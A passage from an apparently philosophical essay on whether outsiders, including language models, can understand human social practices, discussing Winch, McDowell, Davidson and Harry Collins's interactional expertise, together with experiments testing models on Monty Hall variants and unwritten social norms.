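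Evans-Pritchard concluded that the Azande thought logically from mistaken premises, whereas scientific ideas agree with objective reality. Winch accepted most of his account but rejected that verdict. He objected that Evans-Pritchard had used "reality" as if its meaning were clear apart from any particular way of talking and checking. As the blog essay *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) observes, Winch was not merely defending the Azande against disagreement. For Winch, a European who pushes Zande beliefs towards a contradiction that the Azande have no reason to pursue is the one who misunderstands. *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion* (Dennis and Rooke, 2019) uses "Winch moment" to mean the point at which an analyst smuggles in something the analysis did not need, to make a claim the analysis does not support.

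The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had already argued that no one can explain a practice while staying neutral about whether it makes sense. According to Steven Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, MacIntyre held that an explanation of why people take certain criteria to be rational begins with the fact that they *are* rational. If they are not, the explanation has to say why people fail to notice. He discussed Zande rites for securing the people's welfare. When a rite failed, the Azande said someone present had harboured evil thoughts, so they never had to admit that a properly performed rite had failed. A disaster after a correct rite with no evil thoughts would refute their belief in the rites, but the Azande could never be sure they had met such a case. MacIntyre thought the belief could count as rational only for people who had no science or technology from which to learn what it is for a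 method to work.

Winch answered by asking whose standard of rationality MacIntyre had in mind. If it is ours, MacIntyre has assumed that the rites are a failed attempt at something we do better. He treats "the rite influences the harvest" as if "influences" had one meaning everywhere, but its meaning varies even in English. When we ask what made John get married, we are not looking for the same sort of connection as when we ask what made an aeroplane crash. Winch suggested that a harvest rite might instead help people accept that their crops could fail whatever they did. He compared it to a Christian prayer that asks for something and adds "if it be Thy will".

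This suggestion is the weakest part of Winch's essay. He had done no fieldwork among the Azande, and they seem to have used the second chicken as a precaution because they wanted the right answer. Winch could reply that religious people also distinguish true from false, since he accepted that beliefs have to be checked against something independent of what anyone says. But then we can fairly ask what the oracle's verdicts were checked against, which raises MacIntyre's question again.

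Neither man thought the Azande were beyond understanding, so they disagreed less about whether outsiders can understand a practice than they seem to. Winch said that we must extend our concepts to make room for Zande magic, which suggests he thought we could, though he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of how. He also rejected the idea that a society's activities are isolated from one another, each with its own rules, because the same people pray, trade and joke as parts of one life. H. O. Mounce, in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, shares this concern about treating activities as isolated. Some writers had argued that religion is a "language game", Wittgenstein's term for an activity with its own ways of using words, and therefore cannot be criticised from outside. Mounce doubts that Wittgenstein would have agreed, and thinks he would have been wrong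 to do so.

Winch once showed how an outsider might extend familiar concepts to an unfamiliar practice. MacIntyre had cited a report that some Aboriginal Australians carried a stick or stone that they treated as their soul, and that a man who lost it anointed himself as people anoint the dead. MacIntyre could not make sense of this. Winch asked him to think of a man who carries a lock of his lover's hair, loses it and begs her forgiveness as if he had betrayed her. The comparison may not be accurate, but it immediately makes the practice seem intelligible because readers already know about love, loss and death.

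### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

A different argument for step 5 starts from thick concepts, such as "disloyal", which both describe and evaluate something. A woman can be disloyal by repeating a remark, lending a key or sitting silent while someone slanders her friend. In other circumstances, each of these acts would be harmless or even kind. Disloyal acts have nothing obvious in common when seen only as movements and sounds.

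Some philosophers thought that anyone could divide a concept like disloyalty into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. John McDowell argued against this idea in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). If the division were always possible, an outsider could learn the neutral part alone and then predict which new acts people would call disloyal, without trying to see why disloyalty matters to them. McDowell saw no reason to expect this to work, because there might be no neutral feature that grouped just the disloyal acts together. The grouping makes sense only to someone who sees what users of the word care about.

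If McDowell is right, a mind to which our concerns meant nothing could memorise past cases but would go wrong with new ones. But he did not say that an outsider must share those concerns. He remarked in passing that someone can apply a concept without sharing the community's admiration for what it picks out. On his account, the difficulty arises for someone who makes no effort to see the concept's point.

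The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed this in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He wrote that a sympathetic observer can follow a community's use of a thick concept and anticipate new uses without holding the values behind it. An atheist can learn what a congregation would call blasphemous and be right about cases it has never discussed. Williams agreed with McDowell that the observer has to grasp the evaluative point in imagination. She can't treat "blasphemous" as a label for an odd collection of neutral facts. So she doesn't need a participant's grasp of the concept, but she does need to be able to imagine caring about what the believers care about. Williams's observer is a human being who already cares about other things, so his example doesn't show whether a mind that cared about nothing could do the same.

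Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a more radical reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn a word such as "disloyal" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. Unless this is a fluke, the examples have something in common that the children have picked up. Perhaps nobody can say what it is, just as most of us recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. A learner might therefore follow the pattern from examples alone, without ever seeing the point.

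McDowell could answer that a mechanism in the brain may well respond to the pattern, but that this doesn't make the pattern visible in neutral terms to anyone who lacks the outlook. That answer is weaker than it looks against language models, because his outsider has only neutral descriptions to go on, whereas a model learns from text in which people accuse, apologise, forgive and explain why they were hurt. This text contains evaluative words and the contexts in which people use them. Experiments can test how well models handle social rules that nobody has written down. If models do well on new cases, McDowell's argument gives no reason to dismiss the result, and at most it suggests that they have picked up something about what people care about.

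### Could a way of thinking be wholly closed to outsiders?

Readers often took Winch to mean that each society is shut inside its own standards. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the most extreme version of this idea makes no sense. Suppose someone claims that aliens describe the world in a way that is largely true but that no human could ever translate. Davidson asks what "true" could mean here. Our firmest hold on truth in another language comes from sentences such as this one:

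"Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The second half of the sentence gives the German's meaning in English, so anyone who writes it has translated the German. If we cannot translate what the aliens say, we cannot write such sentences for their language. We then have no grounds for saying that they say anything true, or even that their noises are speech.

Davidson supported this with an account of how interpreters work. A newcomer among strangers knows neither what they believe nor what their words mean, and she can't work out either without assuming something about the other. So she has to assume that they are right about most ordinary things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson's example is a man who says "Look at that handsome yawl" as a ketch sails past. Yawls and ketches are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller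 mast stands. The man may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" for both kinds of boat. His companion can ask which is true only because they agree about nearly everything else in view, including that there is a boat.

All this counts against total failure to understand, but it is compatible with a great deal of partial failure. A newcomer might agree with her hosts about weather, food, tools and children and still not understand one of their rites after twenty years. Davidson thought that in such cases there is often no fact about whether the two sides have different concepts or merely different beliefs, but even if he is right, the newcomer still gets the rite wrong.

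Davidson's argument is limited in other ways too. It doesn't apply to apes, which have no language to translate. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson confuses what exists with what we could recognise. Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. A philosopher among them might use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there could be no truths beyond what his people could express, and he would be mistaken. So it is at least coherent to suppose that some minds cannot grasp some of our concepts, and that some have concepts we could never grasp.

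### What the anthropologist already had

Evans-Pritchard learned to consult the oracle, follow quarrels about witchcraft and predict what his neighbours would do. He was not born a Zande, and he eventually went home. If step 5 means that nobody can understand a practice without being a full member of the society, fieldwork of this kind refutes it. A defender can adopt the weaker version, which requires only a shared form of life, and say that Evans-Pritchard already had most of what he needed when he arrived.

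Winch's essay supports this reading. He named three "limiting notions" (birth, death and sexual relations) that he thought shape what any people mean by a human life. In his view, an observer puzzled by a foreign institution should look first at how the people there deal with these three. He took the idea from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who observed in the eighteenth century that all nations have some religion, contract solemn marriages and bury their dead.

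An anthropologist and her hosts also get hungry, feel pain and once depended on adults for everything. Each of the non-human candidates lacks something from this list:

| Shared by anthropologist and hosts | Apes | Language models | Imagined aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that hunger and injury can damage | yes | no | probably, in some form |
| Pain | yes | no good evidence of it | unknown |
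| A long childhood in the care of others | yes | no | depends on the species |
| Birth, sex and kinship | yes, without marriage or inheritance | only as subjects in text | may differ completely |
| Death | they die and lose companions, but may not know that they will die | no clear counterpart | probably, perhaps with a different meaning |
| A language in which hosts can explain and correct | no, beyond simple signs | yes | perhaps, once someone has learned it |

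An ape has a body and a childhood much as a human does, but it cannot ask why a mourner is wearing black. Winch thought this difference between humans and other animals was fundamental. He wrote that human beings have a conception of life as well as living it, and can wonder how they ought to live. A language model has almost the opposite limitation, since it can discuss that question at length but, as far as anyone can tell, has no life of its own to ask about.

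Neither comparison shows which items on the list are essential. Anthropologists share all of them with their hosts, so their success doesn't show whether they would have managed with fewer. A useful test would involve people who lack one item but have the rest. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied such cases, in which people try to acquire a group's understanding through conversation alone.

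The list does suggest where trouble is likely. To learn what counts as jumping a queue, someone needs to know that people dislike waiting and think it fair to take turns, and a description can convey both. It is less clear that a description can convey why a widow keeps her husband's coat for years and is angry with the son who gives it away. A mind that had lost nobody might know that widows do this and predict the anger, yet miss what makes the coat different from an old ticket stub. If it misses something, it should eventually make a mistake about a new case. If it never does, defenders of step 5 have to say what it is missing.

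### Language games with one responsible player

Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, has made the most direct recent attempt to apply these ideas to language models. His paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment. Much of the earlier literature asked whether a model can be a fellow player in a language game. Fenoglio thinks it is more useful to ask where the meaning of an exchange comes from, and he argues that all of it comes from the human. He calls this "asymmetric communication" and sets out three conditions for it.

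First, only the human recipient enforces correctness, using standards from practices that the model does not take part in. Second, only people bear commitments and answer for the consequences. If a clerk sends out a letter that a model drafted and it is wrong, the clerk or her employer has to put it right. Third, an output has standing in a conversation only if a person takes it up, even if only to reject it. Fenoglio draws the idea of commitment from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. On this view, anyone who asserts something must be ready to give reasons for it, and the other speakers keep track of whether she has done so.

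Fenoglio holds that making a model more capable would not change any of the three conditions, because they describe a position among people, not an ability. No behaviour could show that a model had met his standard, which he says is deliberate. His argument therefore can't be used to predict any failure. A model could correctly answer every question about the neighbour and the key, including questions nobody had thought of before, and the conditions would still hold.

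His argument is therefore strongest as an account of participant grasp. A person who breaks a promise can lose friends, and nothing comparable happens to a model that writes "I promise". But he then repeats step 5, concluding that a model *cannot understand* because understanding exists only within shared practices. His main support is Kripke's point that no fact about an isolated system settles what it should do next. But a language model is hardly isolated, since its habits come from human text and people reward and correct its answers in training. A small child is also corrected at first and does little correcting herself, and her complaints have no effect unless adults take them up. She can't yet hold adults to account, but they don't conclude that she understands nothing. A better way to distinguish her from the model is that she cares about the outcome and will in time take on obligations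 of her own.

Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire such a standing under future institutions. So even on his account, the barrier lies in how people and machines now deal with each other, and changing that might remove it.

The argument from Wittgenstein and Winch establishes that anyone who understands a practice must be able to tell what its participants would count as the same act, and must see enough of its point to carry on correctly in new cases. It doesn't establish that only participants can do this, and Williams's observer and the ordinary work of anthropologists are good evidence that others can. No one has proved that a mind sharing much less with us than humans share with each other couldn't understand our practices, but there is no precedent for such a mind understanding them completely. Partial failure is more likely, and it would probably be worst in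 practices that rely heavily on pain, death or dependence on other people.

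## Can talk and text replace taking part?

Harry Collins has studied people who lack something the rest of a group has, such as colour vision or training in physics, but have spent years talking with its members. His findings are encouraging for human outsiders, but he is sceptical about language models. His scepticism starts from a distinction between two kinds of action.

### Salutes and greetings

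A soldier salutes an officer in much the same way every time, so a recruit can give a salute by copying the movement exactly. Greetings depend more on the situation. A woman who says "Morning, how are you?" to her neighbour has greeted him, but if she says it again in the same tone two minutes later, he will wonder whether she is all right. At his wife's funeral, she would need to say something else, or perhaps just put a hand on his arm.

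Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch named the two kinds of action in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). Anyone can reproduce a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a salute, by repeating the movement. With a *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, the movements have to change with the social setting. Collins and Thorne add in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that the same movement in a different setting may seem like a joke, or seem hostile, mad or foreign.

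Keeping a neighbour's trust is polimorphic, meaning that it takes different behaviour in different situations. A woman with her neighbour's spare key usually keeps that trust by staying out of the bedroom, but if she smells smoke coming from there, she keeps it by going in. No list of movements covers both cases, so she has to know what each situation calls for.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

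Much of what she relies on is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not written down or cannot write down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided it into three kinds according to why it is unwritten.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has got round to it, or those who have it keep it to themselves. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists built one from a circuit diagram, stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and found that the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its design, mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, but a builder could do it without knowing why, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

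*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, and she couldn't follow written instructions fast enough while riding. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group does. The cyclist needs it in traffic to judge what drivers in that city will tolerate. Collins thinks people can acquire this kind only through socialisation, which means learning a group's ways of acting and judging by living in it.

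A language model can learn relational knowledge once someone has published it, and it can discuss cycling without being able to ride a bicycle. The dispute is therefore about collective knowledge, such as how often someone can use a neighbour's key before it becomes presumptuous.

### Learning a practice from its talk

*Interactional expertise* is Collins's term for mastery of a field's language without the ability to practise it. Specialist journalists have it, as do some sports coaches who never played. People who can do the work have *contributory expertise*, and they can normally talk about it as well.

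Collins arrived at the idea of interactional expertise through a debate about whether computers need bodies to be intelligent. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a computer could not be intelligent without a body that moved among things as ours do. Doug Lenat, a pioneer of AI, replied that Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently despite having been severely disabled from birth. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepted part of each position. He argued that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual among them can learn it without having such a body.

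Collins applied this to Wittgenstein's talking lion. He argued that lions in general would have no use for the word "chair", because their legs don't bend as ours do and they don't go to conferences. But a lion cub that could converse would learn to talk about chairs as people do if it were brought up in human society. On this view, the cub's ability to talk about chairs depends on its companions' form of life, not on the shape of its own legs.

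Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, state the boldest version, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that someone with interactional expertise alone can, in principle, become so fluent that no language-only test could distinguish them from a practitioner. Collins and Evans offer this as a conjecture to provoke experiments, and admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people. They also concede that Sacks's account of Madeleine is unreliable evidence, since he wrote it for another purpose. The hypothesis needs modifying, they add, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

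The fluency they have in mind goes well beyond knowing the right words. From the mid-1990s Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the team could reduce stray noise far enough, so the full-sized machines needed only their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light inside the instrument that the large machines would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that the prototype hadn't shown. "Of course," Barish replied, but he thought dealing with it would be tedious engineering and no threat to the project.

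Collins could not have built the instrument or done the calculations, but he had found a relevant weakness in an expert's argument. This shows strong functional grasp, but it is further from participant grasp, because the physicists, not Collins, would have had to answer for it if the detectors had failed.

Critics doubt that talk alone can do so much. Collins and Evans discuss Rodrigo Ribeiro's finding that people more deeply immersed in practical work tended to understand it better. They reply that these people also hear more of the relevant conversation, which makes the result hard to interpret. Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but says Collins and Evans use it inconsistently and vaguely.

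### Imitation games

The Cardiff group that Collins and Evans led tests interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired Turing. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest form, in which a judge from one social group puts written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the judge's group and answers naturally, while the other belongs to a different group and pretends to belong to the judge's group. Judges usually ask six to eight questions in about an hour. The organisers encourage them to ask about experiences they think only their own group has, and to focus on the substance of the answers instead of trying to spot a liar.

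The researchers summarise a set of games with a pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The pass rate is 100% if judges do no better than chance, because their right and wrong guesses cancel out, and 0% if they are always right. Jones and Bergen used a different scale for chatbots, on which a perfect imitation scores about 50%.

In the best-known games, people with colour blindness pretended to see colours normally. The researchers report that judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision, in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). They attribute this to colour-blind people having lived since birth among others who talk about red and green. The same series included games about perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, which few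 people grow up hearing discussed. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), by Collins and his co-authors, concludes that people well socialised in a group's language pass as members, while people who are not can be told apart.

In games between blind and sighted people, blind people who pretended to be sighted had a pass rate of 86%, while sighted people who pretended to be blind had a pass rate of 13%. If every judge made a choice, sighted judges were right about 57% of the time and blind judges more than 93%. Collins and colleagues point out that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss being blind. Skill at pretending would not explain so large a gap, since there is no reason to expect blind people to be better liars. But the two sets of judges may have differed, as blind judges could perhaps more easily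 think of practical questions whose answers an outsider would not guess. The number of players was also small.

### A sociologist among physicists

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes how Collins took the test himself in 2005. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

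The test conditions favoured Collins. He and Evans acknowledge that the organisers banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Physicists do a great deal of mathematics, so the test covered their talk about physics but left out much of their work. The physicist Alan Sokal, whose reaction Collins quotes elsewhere, was struck by Collins's skill but said such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research.

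Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so the highest possible score was 32.

| Who answered | Average from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average from two social scientists with no background |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
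| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists thought Collins sounded much more like one of them than their colleagues down the corridor did. The outsiders gave everybody roughly the same marks, so Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool. People who test a language model's social understanding may likewise be unable to tell a fluent answer from a good one if they don't know the practice from the inside.

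Interactional expertise has to be kept up through contact with people who do the work. Collins also found that his own had begun to fade, because by then he was attending only about one meeting a year. When asked why a future detector should go underground, he gave a reason to do with the gravitational pull of moving air, and thought the physicists had got the answer wrong. He later discovered that his explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more.

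A language model has a similar difficulty. *Is Language Social Action?* (Castelle, 2026) lists two obvious differences between language models and human actors: the models have no body, and they can't update their parameters after every exchange. A model can read a new document someone gives it, but between rounds of training it doesn't absorb a group's changing habits as a regular visitor would.

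### Colour without sight

The imitation games show whether someone can pass. Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University looked more directly at what people blind from birth know about colour. They compared 20 such people with 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Their questions included what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of that kind were to have the same colour (Indiana Public Media, 2022, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*).

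Someone who has only memorised "bananas are yellow" can say what colour a banana is, but not whether two bananas will match or why two cars might not. Those answers require knowing something about how fruit ripens and how manufacturers choose paint. The blind participants sometimes gave different answers from the sighted ones, but Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that they too understood that two bananas were likely to match, and why. The study is good evidence against the common intuition, which goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, that blind people can learn isolated facts about colour without real understanding. They still don't know what yellow looks like, but very little of what people do with colour words seems to depend on that.

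Barratt says blind people developed their understanding of colour through language alone. That is fair as a contrast with sight, but it leaves out the rest of their lives. Blind people buy fruit, choose clothes, and get compliments or teasing about them. They have bodies and families, and have experienced trust and disappointment themselves. Colour is also not a social concept, because a lemon reflects light the same way whether or not a community accepts that it does. The experiments show that talk can make up for one missing element in a life that contains the others. A language model lacks nearly all of them, and no game between groups of people can show whether words would make up for that.

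### Reading and upbringing

Collins thinks talk and text would not replace taking part, at least when the words come from the internet. His paper *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) divides human socialisation into three stages. In the family, children learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas. At school, they learn to read and write and are introduced to technical concepts. In higher education or an apprenticeship, people learn the language and skills of a specialism. A language model starts most of the way through the school stage, with written text, and misses the family stage entirely.

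Collins argues that a child's early years work because the child hears a narrow range of things. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he suggests that this is how a child gets the idea that some statements are true, though he says this is speculation. The internet contains every opinion on every subject, and the people with the oddest views are often the most active. A model can learn excellent English from it because nearly everyone there writes fluently, but they don't agree about what is true or decent.

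Collins tests the argument by imagining a baby that is born able to read and spends its infancy with no family but with the whole internet. He thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world, even though it was conscious and human. If he is right, models have a problem that would remain even if they were conscious.

Developers try to make up for a model's lack of socialisation after it has been trained on text. Collins describes preference tuning, in which people rate a model's answers, as "retrospective socialisation", with programmers acting as substitute parents. He worries about who they are and what values they choose. He notes that children are corrected too, but thinks they already have the basic ideas of truth and consistency that make correction work.

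His picture of the internet overlooks differences in the standing of claims. Text records who retracted a claim, who mocked it, and which bodies rejected it, so a model can learn that some statements have better standing than others. Developers also filter the text a model is trained on. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 language models in 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, all 18 gave the experts' answer, no, despite the large amount of writing that claims they do. Collins and Thorne attribute this to the settled scientific literature, perhaps with help from corrections by developers.

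The evidence in the 2024 article is also old. In 2023 Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, and it credited him with books he had not written. A referee objected that a newer version no longer made this mistake. Collins answered that the improvement would be interesting only if somebody explained it, because developers could have patched one error without fixing its cause. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model learns as people do, but anyone asking what a model can do has to take its performance seriously, whatever the mechanism.

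### The paper that physicists ignored

A verdict such as the one on vaccines is widely published. Collins and Thorne think that models face greater difficulty at an earlier stage, when specialists are deciding what deserves their attention. They rely on a 2014 study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of detectors. Its author was a professor of physics, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." All the same, they chose not to study it further. Collins compiled eight reasons:

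1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or anything similar by him.
6. He had few scientific achievements to his name.
7. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, a cause whose time had passed.

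Collins gave the first reason, based on his knowledge of how scientists work, and the physicists gave the other seven. None of the eight comes from testing a language model, and Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to one. They use the list to show how much of an expert judgement comes from conversations within a small group of people who know one another, which models have no access to.

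Some of the reasons still leave traces in writing. Software can count how often an author's work is cited and by whom, and a journal unknown to specialists will seldom appear in their references. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria, but they say physicists would not be comfortable substituting statistics for judgement, since a new idea with no following looks much like a bad one in the statistics. An earlier case partly supports them. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that his colleagues ignored because they no longer trusted his work, and Collins found that no one else he asked had read it. Yet in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. That software was far simpler than a current language model, so the case shows that the judgement is hard to automate, but not that a model would fail at it.

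Ordinary trust is a close parallel. People in a village know who keeps their promises, but most of them would never write it down. A newcomer who had read everything published about the village would still not know whom to trust with a loan.

Collins and Thorne concede that access to speech could make a difference. They can imagine a model joining a community of physicists and picking up understanding from their conversation, much as Collins did. Like him, it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They say the exposure would have to be structured, moving from family to school to specialist group, and that a constant stream of unfiltered speech would be dangerous because nobody could control what the model learned from it. Collins had already suggested in 2024 that a machine might need to be brought up in a family, as researchers once tried with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky.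 He thought that computers were more promising pupils than apes, and that the necessary skills in speech and object recognition no longer seemed out of reach. So for Collins, the barrier lies in how models currently learn, and engineers might remove it.

### The goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem. In the original version, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. She should switch, because her first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance of holding the car.

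In 2023 Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind them. About a year later, models answered this version correctly. Collins and Thorne suspected that the models had learned from people's discussion of Fraser's example, so in April 2025 they wrote a new version. In it, a few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, the contestant picks box A, the host reveals a goat in box C, and the question is whether the contestant should change boxes.

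All 20 language models recommended switching to box B. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. The researchers also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued about the original solution. All ten remaining respondents suggested that a goat might now be worth more. In that case the contestant should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding a goat. One respondent wanted to switch to box C, which was open with the goat visible.

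The difference is large, even if all four discarded replies are counted as failures. It is less clear that the models were wrong. In the question, the survivors agree to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is normally the prize. The people had also just heard the original problem, so the apocalypse would have stood out as the only change. Even so, a person who understood why prizes matter would probably have mentioned the goat. The models treated the car's value as one of the puzzle's rules, but it depends on roads, petrol and other people.

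Collins and Thorne call a related failure "overshadowing", in which a model misses a change in a question because the question resembles a very familiar text. Their example comes from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope. When he asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%, the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

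Collins and Thorne argue from these cases that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more solutions. Elsewhere they claim only that human writing explains one class of sudden gains, and they do not deny that better designs, larger models and better training also bring improvements. This weaker claim is plausible, but the stronger one conflicts with one of their own examples. After models had learned to cope with glass doors, Collins invented a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although it is unlikely that anyone had published that version. Collins and Thorne admit that how the model did it remains a puzzle.

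The apocalypse question can't settle the matter in future either. The article that posed it predicted that models would answer differently within a year or two, because they could learn from the article itself. If models now mention the goat, both sides can explain it. A fair test would need unpublished puzzles, given to both older and newer models.

Unsolved problems in mathematics distinguish better between the two explanations. When a model proves something that nobody had proved before, it can't have absorbed a human solution. It may have taken its methods from human papers, but so do mathematicians. Each such proof is evidence against the claim that models fail whenever a question is new. Collins and Thorne have a partial defence, since they allow that computers may contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress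 consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example, and the search for proofs arguably fits too. But this defence narrows their claim to subjects in which people still have to judge what matters. Trust and citizenship are among those subjects, so success in mathematics would not show that a model could handle them.

### Cultural technologies

Collins asks whether a machine could be socialised the way a person is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think it is a mistake to picture today's models as individual minds. They compare these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know.

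One view of language models uses market prices as a main example. A price condenses many facts about crops, wages and transport into one number, and buyers can act on it without knowing those facts. Similarly, a language model condenses a large amount of human writing into a form that people can search, combine and rewrite. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. The summary loses detail, as a price does, but is still useful. On this view, asking whether a language model understands trust is as odd as asking whether the price of wheat understands farming.

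Farrell and colleagues contrast such technologies with intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, build and revise their own picture of it, and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system could in principle do all this one day, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it. Their judgment of existing systems may need revising, because developers have since given models more ways to act on the world and observe the results.

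The comparison also hides a difference, because a model, unlike a price, can answer questions nobody has put in quite that form, such as what would change if the neighbour had lent out her own key instead of the owner's. A system can be a cultural technology and also have functional grasp. Castelle argues that language is itself social action, so the line between talking about a practice and taking part in one is less sharp than it looks. This is a further difficulty for the comparison, and for Collins too. People apologise, promise and insult each other largely by speaking. If a language model writes an apology to a customer, the customer may accept it and stop complaining, although it is far from clear who has apologised.

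Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or entirely new ones. Experimenters can check this prediction by testing whether a model does well on familiar manners and worse on an odd case that most people would still judge without hesitation.

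## How well do language models know unwritten social rules?

Most everyday manners are unwritten. No sign on a bus forbids singing, but most people would be surprised if another passenger burst into song. If Collins is right, a language model should handle such rules badly, while Farrell and colleagues would expect it to make mistakes mainly in rare situations. Experimenters have now tested models on hundreds of these rules.

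### Jigsaw puzzles in a lift

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. Some are ordinary, such as talking on a bus, but people have probably seldom written about others, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States, who each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

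The researchers gave the models a different question. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, put every question five times and averaged the replies. They then scored people and models by the same formula:

average error = (1/n) Σ |answer − group average|

where n is the number of scenarios and a person's "answer" is simply their own rating.

| Model | Average error | People it beat | People it beat when its estimates were rounded |
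|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average answer than any of the 555 participants did. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so it is fairer to round GPT-4.5's answers too. With rounding, it still came closer than 553 of them.

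A model that could only repeat judgements it had read would not do this well on so many odd combinations. The design extends a 1974 study whose results have been in print for decades, which may have helped the model. But manners have changed since then, and the model must have relied mostly on more general regularities in text.

### Why an average is easier to predict

Suppose five people rate how acceptable it is to eat on a bus, and they answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, and their ratings differ from it by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points, for an average error of 1.6. The woman who answered 8 eats breakfast on the bus and knows that other passengers dislike it. If someone had asked her to predict the average, she might have said 5. But she gave her own rating, as the survey required, and the scoring counts her disagreement as a mistake. A model that answers 5 has an error of zero, although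 it may know no more than she does about what passengers think.

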